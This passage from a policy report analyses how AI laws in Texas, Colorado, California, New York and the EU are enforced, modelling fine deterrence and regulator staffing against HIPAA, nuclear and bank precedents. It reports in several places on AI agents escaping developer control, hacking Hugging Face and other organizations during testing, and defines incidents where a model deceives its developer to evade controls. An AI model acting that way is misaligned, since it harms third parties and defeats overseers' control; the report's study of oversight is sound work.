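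The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce certain sexual material. Because the law requires intent, violations are hard to prove, and a company that causes the same harm through carelessness has not broken it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. After a complaint, the office can demand a written description of the system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limits. It must then give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Fines are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The legislature has had no regular session since it passed the law and next meets in January 2027.

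Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems and to assess each system's impact every year. The replacement, signed on May 14, 2026, drops both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The remaining provisions mostly give individuals rights. A company must give notice before it uses an automated tool to help make decisions such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain it within 30 days and in some cases offer a correction or human review. It must also keep compliance records for at least three years. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, that companies sometimes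 get 60 days to correct a violation and that the law gives individuals no new right to sue.

The impact assessments, now removed, would have been as easy for the attorney general to request as HIPAA's risk analysis. Investigators will instead have to examine how a company handled actual decisions, which takes more work per case.

The attorney general also has to write regulations by January 1, 2027, including a definition of when a tool "materially influences" a decision. In *Colorado Act Legislation*, Taft expects industry and the federal government to oppose the new law as well.

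### Federal attempts to block state laws

Federal opposition can threaten a state's AI law, as it has in Colorado. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that named the Colorado statute. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but the Justice Department can challenge one in court, and on April 24, 2026, it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down. The department argued that the law's diversity provisions treated people differently because of protected characteristics.

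Three days later a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*). Both sides had asked for the pause, so the order is little evidence of whether the challenge would have succeeded. The attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The legislature passed the replacement within weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

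According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

The laws in California, New York and Texas seem not to have faced such a challenge so far. Congress could override all four states' laws with a single statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. New York has prepared for less sweeping federal action by letting its new office accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of its own.

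In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal regulator, an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes such a bill more likely to pass and a federal ban on state AI laws less likely, but President Trump could veto either.

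### Testing bodies without power to fine

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced models but doesn't regulate them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

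Both bodies need developers' agreement to access unreleased models. They can report a dangerous capability to the developer and the government, but they can't fine the developer or order it to change the model. Their researchers therefore don't count as enforcement staff.

A company that dislikes the results of a voluntary test can refuse the next one. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that, from August 2026, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Before then, the EU also relied on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic, for instance, had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

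One advantage of voluntary testing is that a developer may share more with a body that can't punish it. OCR defended its voluntary audits in a similar way, but unlike a testing body, it had the power to follow up on the problems they found.

### How each regulator would learn of a violation

Regulators of advanced AI models can't expect the steady flow of complaints that OCR gets from patients, because the public can't see whether a developer tested a model properly or kept it secure.

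Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* to report an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but not a breach of the duties of general-purpose model providers. Only companies that build on another provider's model can formally complain about such breaches, through a separate channel (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies see more than the public does, but they depend on the provider they would be reporting.

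Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice a violation. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people who work with AI providers and lets investigators ask them further questions without learning who they are. California's law protects employees of advanced AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

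Incident reports are the closest equivalent to HIPAA's breach reports. Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the attack on Hugging Face. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours.

The two states define a reportable incident narrowly. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose model hacked another business without hurting anyone might not have to report the hack under either state's law.

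Incident reports also have the same weakness as HIPAA's breach reports, because they depend on a company noticing an incident and recognizing that it must report it. Large AI developers have lawyers who will know the rules, but the companies may still interpret a vague definition in their own favor.

Published safety frameworks let outsiders help with enforcement. In California, researchers and journalists can compare what a developer promised with what it did and tell the attorney general about any gap. This works only for promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report before releasing a model.

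The AI Office is the only one of these regulators with an explicit power to test general-purpose models itself. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it and can alert it to risks. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as how much computing power a company used.

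Texas and Colorado will depend much more on complaints. New York City's experience with an earlier law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, suggests that complaints can fail to reach the regulator. Braidwood reports that a state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement ineffective and found that 75 percent of calls about these tools to the city's 311 line were misrouted. Job applicants also can't complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used one, so Colorado's requirement to notify people may help enforcement as much as its fines do.

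## Would fines deter AI developers?

California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter a large AI developer, even one that is certain to pay it. The EU's maximum is about a thousand times larger for a company like Anthropic. If the Commission penalized at least one in ten violations, a fine that size could outweigh the gain from many of them. If it penalized violations as rarely as OCR does, the fine would deter only those that gain the developer less than about $14 million.

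### The gain at which a fine stops deterring

Anthropic is a useful example because it published its finances before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), bringing the nine-month total to $33.3 billion.

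The EU caps fines for model developers at 3 percent of worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year" (European Commission, *Article 101*), presumably the year before the Commission decides on the fine. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. A fine in 2027 would depend on revenue for all of 2026, which raises the maximum to $1 billion or more.

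The formula used earlier for health providers multiplies the fine by the chance of paying it and discounts the result for delay. The answer is also the largest gain from a violation that the fine can offset. These are the inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | $1 million | Law, for one violation |
| EU maximum | $1 billion | Calculated from nine months of revenue |
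| Size of the fine | The maximum | Assumption |
| Chance of a fine | 1.5% | Measured, OCR's breach investigations in 2024 |
| Chance of a fine | 10% and 50% | Assumptions |
| Delay | 5 years | Rounded from OCR's 2024 median |
| Delay | 1 year | Assumption |
| Discount rate | 10% a year | Assumption |
| Revenue after 2026 | No growth | Assumption |

| Chance of a fine | Delay | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
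| 1.5% | 5 years | $9,300 | $9.3 million |
| 1.5% | 1 year | $13,600 | $13.6 million |
| 10% | 5 years | $62,100 | $62 million |
| 10% | 1 year | $90,900 | $91 million |
| 50% | 5 years | $310,500 | $310 million |
| 50% | 1 year | $454,500 | $455 million |

A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever it expected to gain more than the amount shown. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so California's full $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, and the EU's $1 billion equals between five and six days.

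The gain from a violation is much harder to estimate. Suppose a developer could skip a safety test and bring all its growth forward by one week. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $415 million for each week. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, a one-week lead would add about $62 million in profit over a quarter. That is 62 times California's maximum fine and more than four times the largest gain the EU's fine can offset at OCR's rate. If the developer had a 10 percent chance of being fined after a five-year delay, the expected EU fine would about equal the gain. The estimate is too high if a single release drives only part of the growth, and too low if the lead lasts longer than a quarter.

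The chance of a fine matters more than the delay before it. Cutting the delay from five years to one increases the threshold by less than half, while raising the chance from 1.5 to 10 percent multiplies it by almost seven. Delay may not help a company facing the EU's fine, because the maximum grows with revenue. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 20 percent a year after 2026, the maximum fine would have a higher present value if imposed five years from now than if imposed next year.

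Both columns probably overstate deterrence because regulators rarely impose the maximum. OCR fined Gums Dental less than 1 percent of what the law allowed, and according to Morrison Foerster, California's fine depends on how severe the violation was. If the Commission typically charged a tenth of its maximum, every EU threshold in the table would fall to a tenth of its listed value.

The $1 million limit applies to each violation, though, and a company can commit more than one. If a court counted each day separately, as HIPAA does, a violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million in California. How courts count violations could therefore matter more than the limit itself. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based the limit on computing costs instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill's penalties as up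 to 10 percent of those costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

### Does OCR's penalty rate fit frontier developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are few enough for a regulator to watch all of them. HIPAA covers about 1.8 million organizations, whereas the AI Office sent its first requests to just over 30 companies. This greatly raises the chance of an investigation, but not necessarily the chance that an investigation leads to a penalty, which was 1.5 percent for OCR. OCR investigated every large breach and still penalized very few organizations, partly by choice. If the Commission investigated 30 companies every year and penalized them at the same rate, it would impose about one fine every two years.

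Public attention may push regulators to be stricter and faster with AI developers. OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company less than four months later, on November 16 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He had served a subpoena about seven weeks before suing (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). By contrast, OCR needed at least 44 months to propose each of the 2024 fines with known dates. The lawsuit is only a first step, however, and OpenAI is contesting the state's account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

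A damaged reputation could cost a developer more than a fine. According to Dina, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. Losing those two would have cost about $1.1 billion a year, eight times the largest fine the EU could have imposed on that year's revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors.

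But there is little sign that customers punished either company for the July incidents. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the quarter in which it disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter, though Nolan mentions price cuts and discounts as a drag on revenue, not the incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law it had opposed. That shows the company felt some pressure, but supporting a stricter law is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down research.

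Fines are also weaker against AI developers, partly because the developers' duties are vague. A HIPAA investigator can check whether a clinic has a risk analysis, but nobody has settled how much testing is enough for a model that can find new security flaws. The Commission must also show that a developer acted intentionally or negligently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators soften strict duties in practice, because their policies often let a company that followed official guidance fix the problem without being penalized. It adds that regulators find it hard to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures because no system of rules can remove all risk. Such penalties can also fail in court, as in the M.D. Anderson case, where the court threw out a $4.3 million fine partly because HHS's rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption.

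Violations are also easy to hide, and sometimes the company misses them too. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Employees could reveal more, but California's legislature narrowed their whistleblower protections in late amendments, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

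Developers have more to gain from speed than health providers do. A dentist who skips a risk analysis saves some time and money, but an AI developer that skips a test may reach customers before a rival. Pausing is also expensive because the developer has already promised to pay for computing power. Nolan puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion. An earlier draft of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion for infrastructure, and Dina reports that the company can't cancel about 80 percent of that spending or must pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity.

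Finally, the harm may come long before any penalty. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about two and a half days. California's maximum fine is $1 million, a thousandth of the damage that its law uses to define a catastrophe. No fine would repair that damage, and a developer that caused a large enough disaster might no longer exist to pay one.

A frontier developer's chance of being penalized for a serious and public failure is probably well above 1.5 percent, but it could easily be below 1.5 percent if the failure stays inside the company.

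### Five-year cases and short-lived models

Developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic's price cuts between the second and third quarters of 2026 came with new versions of its models, according to Nolan. Assuming a developer released one new version every quarter, it would release 20 during a five-year case. Even with yearly releases, the model at issue in the case would be five versions out of date by the end.

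OCR can accept this kind of delay more easily than an AI regulator could. A hospital that had no risk analysis in 2019 still needed one in 2024, so a late settlement could improve its security. By the end of a five-year AI case, the engineers who tested the model might have left, and the developer would probably have withdrawn it, so an order to fix it would protect nobody. A late decision would be more useful if it concerned practices that outlast a model, such as how the company isolates its tests or monitors its agents.

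The EU expects some cases to be slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The restarts would stop a company from escaping a fine by stalling, but they would also reduce the pressure on the Commission to finish.

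### Businesses that only use AI

Deployers, the businesses that use AI systems without developing them, resemble health providers much more closely than developers do. There are many of them, most are not technology companies, and some will not know that a law applies to them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyze customers' emotions to choose advertisements. Under the EU's transparency rules, the shop must put up a clear notice. Its owner may know as little about the AI Act as many of the organizations in OCR's pilot audits knew about HIPAA.

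Low maximum fines are not the main problem here. In the EU, deployers face the same limit as developers for most violations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. Colorado's maximum is only $20,000, but a notice or an explanation may cost a small business very little. If the fine came a year later, at the same discount rate, Colorado's maximum could offset a saving of about $270 with a 1.5 percent chance of being fined, $1,800 with a 10 percent chance and $9,100 with a 50 percent chance.

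The chance of a fine is probably far below any of these. In 2024, an organization without a proper risk analysis had about a 1 in 110,000 chance of a HIPAA penalty. At that rate, the expected penalty under Colorado's maximum fine would be 18 cents. Europe may not do better soon, because by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, according to 高.

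Letters, investigations and clear instructions therefore seem more likely than larger fines to get deployers to comply. Regulators could also reach many deployers at once through the companies that sell them AI. If a hiring tool automatically gave applicants the required notice, thousands of employers would comply with that requirement even if they had never read the law.

### Orders and approvals

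A regulator that can stop a product doesn't need a fine large enough to deter its developer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new power to restrict a model. If Anthropic earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for 27 days would cost it about $1 billion in revenue, as much as the maximum fine, and the loss would begin immediately.

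California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a court order can matter more than penalties. The state sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. Xinhua reports that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. Counting a violation for every user OpenAI allegedly misled could make it far larger. The suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. Taking the profits would remove the financial gain from those practices, but the court would first have to work out how much of OpenAI's income came from unsafe testing.

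The main objection to such orders is that the regulator has to know what to order. A judge can order OpenAI to isolate its tests, but may not know whether the new barriers will hold. Withdrawing a model would also hurt the hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on it, so a regulator might use the power as rarely as OCR uses fines.

A developer in a hurry has a strong reason to answer a regulator's questions quickly if it needs approval in advance, whereas under a system of fines it gains from delay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests making participation a condition of access to the newest AI chips.

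A rule requiring approval only for public release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which experimental models carried out during testing. Extending the rule to training and testing could have caught it, but would involve the regulator in a company's daily research.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, gives the main argument against strict controls, which is that they may deny a country's citizens the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much, since developers elsewhere would carry on. This objection is strong for a country with few frontier developers and much weaker for the United States, where several of the leading ones are based. The paper still favors an expert regulator with enforcement powers. It also argues that most of the economic gain will come from using AI, not developing it, which suggests that rules for a few developers need not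 harm the rest of the economy much.

### Disclosure and the temptation to stay silent

Disclosure rules require less of the regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls them the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a disclosure law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) agrees that companies should design and disclose their own safety practices, but wants governments to check the companies' claims and obtain enough information about serious incidents.

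The weakness is that a company may have little to disclose under the law's definitions. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. A narrow definition leaves out near misses, which are the best chance to learn before a disaster.

Heavy fines can discourage developers from reporting incidents if reporting makes a fine more likely. Suppose a developer that reports an incident has a 50 percent chance of a $1 billion fine, while one that hides it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined the same amount. Reporting would cost $500 million on average and hiding would cost $100 million. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to raise the fine for a hidden incident above $5 billion, five times the EU's maximum for Anthropic,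 or lower the fine for a reported incident below $200 million.

The chances in this example are invented, and there seems to be no study of whether penalties discourage AI companies from reporting. But companies do have an incentive to report less. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control, and the state put the number in its lawsuit. Other developers may decide to count their own incidents less carefully. They could also decide to disclose more, because the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of withholding details and answering subpoenas mostly with public material.

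A law can encourage developers to report incidents by fining a failure to report more heavily than the incident itself, or by keeping reports confidential. California's SB 53 takes the second approach, exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. This limits the damage that reporting does to a developer's reputation, but it also keeps the reports from researchers and journalists who might notice a pattern.

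### Payments to victims and penalties for executives

Lawsuits by victims can cost far more than a regulator's fine, as Lehigh Valley's $65 million class settlement did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature dropped liability provisions from its AI law after the industry lobbied against the bill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using liability suits to control frontier developers, but accepts that developers must bear at least part of the cost of the harm they cause.

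The main problem with liability is that it depends on the damage done rather than the danger created. Hugging Face found that the attackers had reached five customer datasets, so the victims' losses may be modest even though hundreds of AI agents had escaped their developer's control. A catastrophe, however, could cost more than any developer can pay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. That would easily cover any likely lawsuit, but not the worst outcomes described in its own prospectus.

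Penalties for individual executives would avoid the problem of scale. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that earns that much in eight minutes, but it would matter to most managers, and a ban from the industry would matter even to very rich ones. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has conduct rules for senior managers in finance. Firms must report breaches, and the authority can penalize the managers responsible, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

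Showing which executive was at fault would often be hard, since many teams contribute to a model's training, testing and release. Managers who feared a personal penalty might also prefer not to hear about problems, or discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. A law could address this by making one named person responsible for finding out about problems, so that ignorance would itself be a violation. There seems to be no evidence yet on how AI executives would respond to personal penalties.

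## How many people would an AI regulator need?

A regulator would need about 130 people to supervise 15 frontier developers closely. A state office for complaints about AI in hiring, lending and care would need about 17. A US federal regulator that did both jobs and also carried out audits would need about 1,000. These are middle estimates from a simple workload model. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the true numbers could be several times smaller or larger.

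### The workload model

An office's casework is the number of cases of each type multiplied by the hours each one takes. Dividing the total by the hours one person can work in a year gives the number of caseworkers. The office also needs managers, lawyers and technical staff, so the full formula is

staff = s × (n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + …) ÷ H

where n is the number of cases of one type, h is the hours per case, H is the productive hours per person, and s is the total number of posts for each caseworker.

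Two of these inputs, H and s, are the same in all the estimates below. H is 1,500 hours, because a full-time US employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year and spends perhaps a quarter of them on leave, holidays, training and meetings. The value of s is 2, or one support post for each caseworker. OCR had about three posts per investigator in 2022 (178 posts for 60 investigators), but some of the staff who weren't investigators screened complaints, which the model counts as casework.

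Some regulators already plan this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) budgets at least 175 hours for one type of engineering inspection. It recently decided to do that inspection every three years instead of every year, which lowers the average to about 58 hours per plant per year.

The formula gives the staff an office needs to keep up with new cases. If it has fewer, unfinished cases accumulate:

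next year's backlog = this year's backlog + arrivals − closures

OCR's open HIPAA complaints grew by 2,028 in 2024 by this rule. Its open compliance reviews fell by 67.

A large backlog can last for years. According to HHS, nearly 900,000 Medicare appeals were waiting for a hearing at the end of fiscal 2015, and the department did not clear them until fiscal 2023. Its judges now decide about 46,000 appeals a year, and at that pace the old backlog would have taken almost 20 years to clear.

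### OCR's rate of work

OCR completed 2,167 HIPAA investigations in 2024. HHS last reported the number of investigators for 2022, when OCR had 60. With that many in 2024, each would have completed about 36 investigations. OCR told the inspector general in 2024 that it had fewer than 100 investigators. If it had close to 100, each completed about 22.

An investigator handling 36 cases a year could spend an average of at most 42 hours on each. The real average was lower, because the same investigators also handle OCR's civil rights cases.

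This rate is a poor standard for a new regulator because it comes from an office under strain. OCR reached it while doing no audits, closing most eligible complaints with a letter, and taking years over the cases that ended in a penalty. The average also combines disputes over one patient's file with investigations of whole hospital networks.

OCR itself provides a test of the model. If screening a complaint takes one hour and an investigation takes 40, OCR's HIPAA work in 2024 would have needed 153 posts, including 77 caseworkers. OCR had 136 posts that year for all the laws it enforces, so it probably did not have enough staff to spend even 40 hours on each investigation.

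### Supervising frontier developers

The first estimate is for a regulator that continuously watches 10 to 20 frontier developers. All rows of the table except the last two are assumptions, and the numbers of releases, incidents and formal cases are per year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Routine supervision, hours per developer | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
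| Model releases per developer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Hours to review a release | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Incidents per developer | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to investigate an incident | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Formal cases, all developers | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Hours per formal case | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total hours (calculated)** | 24,000 | 96,000 | 350,000 |
| **Posts needed (calculated)** | 32 | 128 | 467 |

In the middle column, two people work full time on each developer's routine supervision, reading its safety reports, checking its security and talking to its staff. Other staff spend four person-months on each new model, and a team spends two person-years on each formal case.

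The low and high columns are extremes because they use the low or high value, respectively, for every input. The 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units fall between the low and middle estimates, but they have more than 30 companies to watch.

The number of incidents could easily exceed even the high assumption. If each took 200 hours to investigate, the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI would require at least 21 posts. A regulator would probably group similar incidents, as OCR does with complaints about the same problem.

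### A state complaints office

The second estimate is for a state of six million people, roughly Colorado's population. OCR receives about 89 HIPAA complaints a year for every million Americans. At that rate, the state would produce about 500 complaints a year. The low column uses half that number, and the high column uses twice that number.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
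| Complaints a year | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | OCR's rate, halved and doubled |
| Hours to screen each | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumption |
| Share investigated | 5% | 20% | 40% | OCR in 2024, assumption, OCR up to 2012 |
| Hours per investigation | 40 | 80 | 120 | OCR's rate, doubled and tripled |
| Large statistical cases a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | Assumption |
| Hours per large case | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Assumption |
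| **Total hours** | 1,750 | 13,000 | 67,000 | Calculated |
| **Posts needed** | 2 | 17 | 89 | Calculated |

In the middle estimate, an AI complaint gets twice as many hours as OCR can spend on a HIPAA complaint. A HIPAA case can depend on a single document or date, but an investigator looking into a rejected job application has to learn what the software did, what the employer did with the result and whether other applicants fared differently.

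The right statistical test is not always obvious. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will offend again. The company that built it checked whether it was equally accurate for different racial groups, and it roughly was. But the audits did not detect that the program tended to overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants and underestimate the risk posed by white defendants.

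Finding a pattern like that across a large employer's decisions takes much more work than answering one complaint. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, has asked for more money in 2027, partly for such work. The law firm NT Lakis says the request describes cases that need economists, statisticians, expert witnesses and extensive data from employers.

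An office this small can fall behind quickly. A caseworker completes about 19 investigations a year at 80 hours each. If one of the nine caseworker posts stayed vacant for five years, the office would have a backlog of about 94 cases, nearly a year's worth.

The number of complaints is very uncertain. It could be close to zero if people don't know that a company used AI on them, or it could be much higher than for HIPAA. Ireland's privacy regulator took on 3,385 formal complaints in 2025 from a population of about 5.4 million. At that rate, the state would receive about 3,700 complaints and the middle estimate would rise from 17 posts to 94.

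### A national regulator with audits

A federal regulator would supervise the frontier developers and handle complaints from the whole country. The middle column below assumes 30,000 complaints a year, about as many as OCR receives under HIPAA, and 1,000 audits. It also assumes that an audit takes as long as an investigation, and it uses the same other inputs as the state office. The table gives the hours for each task.

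| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising frontier developers | 24,000 | 96,000 | 350,000 |
| Screening 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 complaints | 15,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Investigating 750, 6,000 or 24,000 of them | 30,000 | 480,000 | 2,880,000 |
| 10, 20 or 40 large statistical cases | 10,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 200, 1,000 or 5,000 audits | 8,000 | 80,000 | 600,000 |
| **Total hours** | 87,000 | 756,000 | 4,170,000 |
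| **Posts needed** | 116 | 1,008 | 5,560 |

In the middle column, investigating complaints takes nearly two thirds of the work and supervising the frontier developers takes about an eighth. A thousand audits would need about 107 posts, far fewer than the complaints, and would reveal violations that nobody had complained about.

HHS estimated a cost of $180,000 for each new OCR enforcement post in 2024. At that rate, the middle staffing estimates come to about $181 million a year for the national regulator, $23 million for the frontier supervisor and $3 million for the state office. OCR's appropriation is $39.8 million.

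### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table lists the three assumptions that change each result most when one assumption is varied at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Regulator and middle estimate | Assumption | Posts at its low value | Posts at its high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier supervisor, 128 | Routine hours per developer | 98 | 188 |
| | Number of developers | 89 | 167 |
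| | Hours to review a release | 108 | 168 |
| State office, 17 | Share of complaints investigated | 9 | 28 |
| | Number of complaints | 11 | 29 |
| | Hours per investigation | 12 | 23 |
| National regulator, 1,008 | Share of complaints investigated | 528 | 1,648 |
| | Number of complaints | 648 | 1,728 |
| | Hours per investigation or audit | 635 | 1,381 |

For both complaint-handling offices, the number of staff needed depends most on the share of complaints investigated, followed closely by the number of complaints. A regulator can choose how many complaints to investigate but not how many it receives. OCR coped with its staff shortage largely by limiting how many it investigated. A legislature that funds an AI regulator to investigate only the low share of complaints should expect most people who complain to get a letter instead of an investigation.

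At OCR's support ratio of three posts per caseworker, all three middle estimates would rise by half, to 192, 26 and 1,512.

### Nuclear plants

The NRC is the closest US example of continuous supervision. It stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant to watch its operation daily, and sends specialist teams from regional offices. The middle estimate takes its figure of two people per developer from this arrangement, so only the rest of the estimate can be checked against the NRC.

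A nuclear plant with two reactors receives 2,012 hours of standard inspection a year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The middle estimate for an AI developer is 6,400 hours, about three times as many. If each developer needed only as much inspection as a two-reactor plant, 15 developers would require about 40 posts.

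But inspections are a small part of the NRC's work on reactors. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 280 posts for inspecting 95 operating reactors. The number rises to 445 for all oversight, and to 1,276 once licensing, research, training and management are included. (The last figure also covers 29 smaller facilities, such as research reactors.) The NRC would therefore have about five oversight posts per operating reactor, or about 13 posts of all kinds. The middle estimate for AI is between eight and nine posts per developer, which seems reasonable if the regulator also has to develop its own tests and standards, and generous if it only inspects.

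The NRC is now reducing its inspections. In February 2026, its staff proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut inspection hours by 38 percent. The commissioners have since approved the main revisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Congress and President Trump had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient or less burdensome.

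The staff also had safety data to support the cut. Events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. An AI regulator has no such record yet, so it would have little basis for deciding that a developer needs fewer hours of supervision. Its supervisors would also have to keep up with a product that changes several times a year, whereas a reactor's basic design stays the same for decades.

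### Large banks

US bank regulators also keep examiners assigned to the largest firms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has more than 2,000 examiners. It doesn't seem to publish how many work on each large bank, so we can't use bank staffing to check the estimate for developers directly.

Research on bank supervision provides good evidence that supervisors' hours matter. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors and found that supervision significantly affected banks' risk. They also found large economies of scale. In a VoxEU summary, they report that a bank rated 3 gets 66 percent more hours than a safer bank rated 1, and that doubling a bank's assets has about the same effect. If AI developers are similar, one that doubles in size needs more supervision,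 but not twice as much.

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors gave large banks 65 percent more attention and small banks 19 percent less. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this shift increased risk on average across all banks. A national AI regulator with too few people might make a similar shift after a serious incident at a frontier developer, moving staff away from complaints about hiring and lending.

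### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces EU privacy law against many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. It also handles ordinary complaints, so it resembles a smaller version of the national regulator.

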